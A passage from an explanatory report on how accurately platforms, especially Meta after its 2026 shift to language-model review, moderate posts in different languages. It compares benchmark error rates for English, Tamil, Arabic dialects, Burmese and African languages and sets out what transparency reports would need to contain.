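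Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives less protection to people who appeal less. They want platforms to label a result "uninformative" when the records could not have revealed a problem. For instance, if users can appeal only 2% of removals in a language, reversals can never exceed a 3% budget. This label would often be accurate for Somali or Amharic. Regulators can't judge from such a result whether moderation works, but they would learn where they can find out only by sampling posts.

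### What a usable report would contain

Agarwal and colleagues list the minimum that a platform would have to publish for outsiders to check its claims. Davy wants platforms to publish precision, recall and prevalence. A report combining the two would contain the following for each language and type of violation:

- the number of removals, how many users could appeal, how many did, and how many removals the platform reversed, all for the same group of posts
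- the number of reported posts that the platform first left up and later removed
- precision, from a random sample of removed posts
- recall and prevalence, from a random sample that includes posts still online
- the size of each sample, who labelled it, and how often they agreed
- targets for precision and recall, with the date on which the platform set them

The Hebrew case shows why a report should also state whether a classifier exists and whether the platform has switched it on for posts, comments and adverts. Arabic figures would have to be separate for each major dialect, or good results in Egyptian could hide poor ones in Iraqi. Reporting the number of reviewers who know the language would help readers interpret a low reversal rate.

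The most obvious objection is cost. The earlier worked example required about 79,000 labelled posts to estimate how many violations were still online. One person reading 100 posts an hour would need 790 hours, which would cost about $16,000 at the $20 an hour the Twitter study assumed for English, or $47,000 if three people read each post. Meta can easily afford this for one language, but its only Maltese reviewer would need about 20 weeks to read the sample. The cost per user is also much higher for Maltese than for German, because Maltese has far fewer users but needs nearly as large a sample.

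Costs multiply when a platform reports on each policy separately. Facebook's EU report lists 14 main types of violation, which makes 336 combinations across 24 languages. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring targets only where there are enough posts for the check to work, and publishing the share of combinations that have a target. This would save money but could exempt the smallest languages. A platform could instead measure only hate speech and incitement separately in each language with a substantial number of users, and report a worldwide average for spam.

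A platform could also manipulate the figures by setting a target too low to miss, rejecting more appeals to reduce the count of admitted mistakes, or moving difficult posts into a category without a target. Agarwal and colleagues would make platforms publish their internal targets and explain every change. They would also fix the definition of each group of posts in advance. These rules would not stop a platform from rejecting valid appeals, so an outsider would still have to recheck a sample of the rejected appeals.

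Facebook raised a different objection in 2019, telling its experts that ambiguous posts would complicate such measures. According to Davy, it was already using these measures internally. Ambiguity is a real problem, since even native speakers agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, but a platform can deal with it by publishing how often its labellers disagreed.

Detailed figures might also help abusers. If a platform published a recall of 5% in Somali, extremists would learn where their posts are least likely to be removed, although many have probably found out by trying, as some Quechua speakers have. A platform could give the most sensitive figures only to regulators and researchers. The DSA already allows approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms, and Davy sees this as one way to obtain figures missing from the public reports. The research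 must concern risks in the EU, so a researcher could use this right to ask how well Facebook moderates Somali posts in Sweden, but not in Somalia.

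## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models in 2026

Most published error rates for Facebook and Instagram cover decisions by both classifiers and human reviewers. In 2026 Meta began replacing much of the human work with large language models, which can judge a post against a written rule without separate training for each kind of violation. Meta says the models make fewer mistakes and work in more languages. Some employees say the models misjudge posts, especially in languages other than English. Neither Meta nor these employees have supported their claims with error rates for individual languages.

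### Changes to detection, review and staffing

In January 2025 Meta decided to aim its automatic detection at severe violations, such as those involving drugs or terrorism, and to review less serious ones only after a user reported them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that Meta also dropped some rules, including limits on certain criticisms of immigrants, women and transgender people. Narrower detection should reduce wrong removals, because the software can't wrongly flag a post for a violation it no longer looks for. It should also miss more violations, though posts that the new rules permit no longer count as violations.

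Misses are likely to increase most where people rarely report posts, as in Myanmar in 2018, or struggle with the reporting form, as in Afghanistan. Arabic speakers may have benefited less than others from the fall in wrong removals, because Meta still used automatic detection for terrorism and many of the disputed removals of their posts came under its policy on dangerous organisations.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among the firms that had supplied moderators. According to Meta (2026), people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as ruling on appeals against disabled accounts. The new systems can reduce over-removal and under-removal at once if they are better at telling violations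 from permitted posts. Simply flagging more or fewer posts would reduce one error while increasing the other, as moving a threshold does.

On 25 June the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of review work for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). AI was already doing about half of all content review. The 90% refers to review work, although the title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies it to staff.

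The effect of replacing reviewers with a model depends on who reviewed the content before. If the model replaces reviewers who know the language well and performs worse than they did, over-removal and under-removal both rise. But Meta had no Irish-speaking reviewer in early 2025, and the leaked documents described reviewers with almost no knowledge of Iraqi Arabic. Even a mediocre model could reduce both kinds of error in Irish and Iraqi Arabic.

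The models may also repeat human reviewers' mistakes. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those included decisions like the four mistaken ones on the Burmese post about China, the models may have learned the same error. They also have fewer past decisions to learn from in languages with few reviewers.

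Meta was also cutting staff at the time. In May 2026 it announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in platform safety teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, puts the layoffs at about 10% of staff. One employee told The Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran content moderation and that some had lost half or two-thirds of their people (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

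Wrong removals and missed violations both last longer if fewer reviewers can reverse removals or act on reports, although having fewer staff does not change a model's first decision. Routing Arabic content by dialect also depends on having these reviewers.

### Languages spoken by 98% of people online

Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. It also says that the systems can adapt to regional slang and code words, and that it can increase capacity in any language as needed. This could help people whose languages never had a classifier.

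Meta does not list the languages it covers or say how accurate a system must be in a language before that language counts as covered. The 98% is also a share of people, many of whom speak more than one language. Someone who speaks Quechua and Spanish would count as covered even if the system worked only in Spanish.

The early test results in the announcement mostly concern scams, stolen accounts and people impersonating celebrities. The result closest to ordinary moderation is for adult sexual solicitation, where the systems caught twice as many violations as review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. Meta gave no results for hate speech or for any particular language.

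### What Meta and its employees say

Meta's main evidence is a statement it gave The Guardian in November 2026, quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta said that in the latest tests the systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" when enforcing the rules, while finding 10% more actual violations.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. By Meta's figures, the models would wrongly remove 87 and correctly remove 990 instead of 900, so precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. Both types of error would fall modestly, but recall could still be low. If the reviewers had found 20% of all violations, the models would find 22%.

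In its statement, Meta does not say which languages or rules the tests covered, or who decided the right answers. It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta had already given the same two percentages in June, when The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reported that the company had recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

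Employees told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up, and that affected users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. The Financial Times had heard similar complaints in June, when an insider said the models still removed or hid harmless content and had too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise also mentions internal criticism, which Meta rejects, that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance.

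These employees can see decisions that outsiders can't, so their complaints deserve some weight. However, they are anonymous, and neither Harrison Dupré nor The Decoder reports any error rates from them or says which languages their complaints concern. People who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also judge the models harshly.

bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group may simply have heard about more cases, and the totals do not show how many takedowns were wrong or which languages the users wrote in.

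Meta replied that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy were "baseless" and that users can appeal, but its reply did not address the complaint about languages.

### How a better average can hide a worse language

Meta and its employees could both be right. In this invented example, small languages account for 2% of the wrong removals reviewers make and 2% of the violations they find.

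| | Large languages | Small languages | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals by reviewers | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong removals by the model | 83,000 | 4,000 | 87,000 |
| Violations found by reviewers | 490,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Violations found by the model | 545,000 | 5,000 | 550,000 |

Overall, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations, as in Meta's statement. But in the small languages, it makes twice as many wrong removals and finds half as many violations. It could find no violations in the small languages and still reach the same 10% overall increase by finding 12% more in the large ones instead of 11%.

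The average could equally fail to show an improvement in the small languages. If the model had halved wrong removals in those languages, that would have lowered the overall total by only one more percentage point. Telling these cases apart requires separate figures for each language.

### Commercial services in English

Independent tests give some idea of how well automated moderation works, though they do not cover Meta's own system. Even in English, commercial services make many mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five services in 2024. The table shows the results for one of their four datasets, a collection of real posts that focuses on implicit hate and stereotypes.

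| Service | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 13% | 25% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 22% | 55% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 32% | 42% |
| Google Natural Language | 50% | 22% |

Results also varied with the kind of text. On longer comments with more explicit hate, Amazon's service missed about 8% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. Google's missed 2% of the hateful comments but wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless ones. In another test, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were hateful.

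The audit used only English texts and did not compare older models with newer ones, so it can't show whether newer models narrow the gap between English and other languages. It does suggest that matching English would be a low standard. For example, a service that missed half of the implicit hate in both English and Somali would have no gap between the two languages but would still protect users poorly in both.

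### The same post in English, Tamil and a mixture

Many people mix languages within a sentence, as Tamil speakers do with English in Tanglish. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) tested how this affects moderation by comparing decisions on 3,017 English texts with decisions on Tanglish and Tamil versions of the same texts. Any change in the decision therefore came from the wording rather than from a different choice of posts.

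The system used a classifier trained on English and two thresholds set using English texts. It allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

| Version | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Hateful posts allowed | All posts sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Mixed Tamil and English | 10.4% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
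| Tamil | 6.0% | 0.9% | 63.7% |

Mixing the languages changed the decision on more than a quarter of the posts. For example, the system allowed the English statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group, but flagged the mixed-language version. Wrong flags rose by half, and misses fell. Much of the fall came from the system sending uncertain posts to a person, so the classifier had not become better at recognising hate speech.

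The low miss rate in Tamil depends on people reviewing almost two-thirds of the posts. If a language model did most of that review, as it might under Meta's plan, the final error rates would largely depend on how well the model handled Tamil.

Another classifier in the study, MetaHateBERT, wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless posts in English and 44% in the mixed versions. The study tested older, smaller classifiers rather than large language models, so it doesn't show whether newer models narrow the gap. Real Tanglish may also be harder to classify, because software wrote the mixed versions and the researchers discarded about a quarter of its output.

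### Larger models in Arabic and romanised Hindi

Sabadin and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the gap. They tested a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 moderation model that its makers say covers 119 languages. The ranking score in the table is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless look-alike. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each cell shows the small version first, then the larger one.

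| Language | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% → 26% | 15% → 9% | 0.73 → 0.84 |
| Arabic | 43% → 29% | 50% → 63% | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23% → 20% | 72% → 77% | 0.54 → 0.54 |

The larger model was much better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart in English and eight other languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi. The gap between its miss rates in English and Arabic was 55 percentage points, compared with 35 for the smaller model.

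The larger model flagged about a third fewer harmless sentences in both English and Arabic, but in Arabic this was mostly because it was more lenient overall, so it also flagged fewer hateful sentences.

The two versions differ in size, not age, and their makers designed them to judge requests to chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues also cite *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which tested hate speech detection in low-resource Southeast Asian languages. Accuracy was lowest in Tagalog, and implicit hate remained hard to detect.

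### Errors in Arabic dialects

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several models detected harmful requests to an AI system in formal Arabic and five dialects. Native speakers wrote the 24,051 requests, about 80% of which were harmful. The best model was MARBERTv2, an older kind of language model trained on about a billion Arabic tweets and then on labelled requests from this collection. On 4,810 test requests, it missed 79 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones.

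MARBERTv2's misses outnumber its wrong flags only because most of the requests were harmful. If the test set had the same proportion of harmful requests as the whole collection, the model missed about 2% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones.

The researchers also tested four general-purpose language models, giving each a few examples instead of training it. They published no separate error rates for these, but the rates follow from two figures they did publish. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests missed and *f* the share of safe ones wrongly flagged. If 80% of the requests are harmful, then:

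- 1 − accuracy = 0.8*m* + 0.2*f*
- 1 − average recall = (*m* + *f*) ÷ 2

When each request came with a label for its dialect, Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, had an accuracy of 83% and an average recall of 68% (the mean of the shares of harmful and safe requests labelled correctly). These figures imply that it missed about 7% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged about 57% of safe ones. Across both versions of the test, the four models missed roughly 7% to 16% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 29% to 57% of safe ones. Their accuracy of 81% to 84% was barely higher than the 80% they would have scored by labelling every request harmful.

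These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and without an English comparison the test can't show whether newer models narrow the gap. It does show that wrong flags can be the larger problem when a model has no training on the task. Similarly, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models tended to label ambiguous content as offensive.

GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, erred in the other direction when Zaghouani and colleagues used it to judge whether chatbots had given unsafe answers to harmful Arabic requests. It agreed with a human on 78% of 242 answers, and most of its mistakes were failures to flag unsafe ones. Judging answers is a different task from judging requests, so this result does not show whether stronger models in general miss more than they wrongly flag.

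Even MARBERTv2 was less accurate in some dialects than others. About 60 of its 143 errors were in Moroccan Arabic, which made up a tenth of the test. A shortage of labels does not explain this, because Moroccan had more labelled examples than Egyptian. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training text contained too little North African Arabic.

The model's excellent score in Palestinian Arabic may overstate its ability. All the safe Palestinian requests were in the adult content category and none of the harmful ones were, so a model could tell them apart by subject alone. The model's weakness in Moroccan Arabic is probably real, because it also scored much lower there than in formal and Syrian Arabic, where safe and harmful requests shared subjects.

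### Burmese and African languages

Newer models are better at detecting hate speech in Burmese. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 hateful and 200 harmless Burmese texts, with the distorted spellings that people use to evade detection left in.

| Developer | Older model and score | Newer model and score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 52.3 | GPT-5: 60.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2 Flash: 57.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 68.7 |
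| Meta | Llama 3.3: 29.5 | Llama 4 Maverick: 52.5 |

Aung and colleagues adjusted the scores to account for guessing. If a score of zero means guessing between the two labels, GPT-4o's 60.2 corresponds to labelling about 80% of the 400 texts correctly, and GPT-5's 68.7 to about 84%. The difference would be about 16 texts, which is fairly small.

The scores combine wrong flags and misses, so a model that removed jokes about split peas could score the same as one that left up calls to kill. Results in Burmese have improved, but the test has no English counterpart, so it cannot show whether English improved just as fast. The study did not include Muse Spark, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

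The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) evaluated models on seven general language tasks in 14 languages, but not on moderation. Every model did better on average in English than in the African languages. The gap nearly disappeared in one task, sorting texts by topic, where Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. In translation, scores were highest for Swahili and among the lowest for Wolof. As with the earlier test on African news articles, these topic-sorting results do not measure how many posts a model would wrongly remove or miss.
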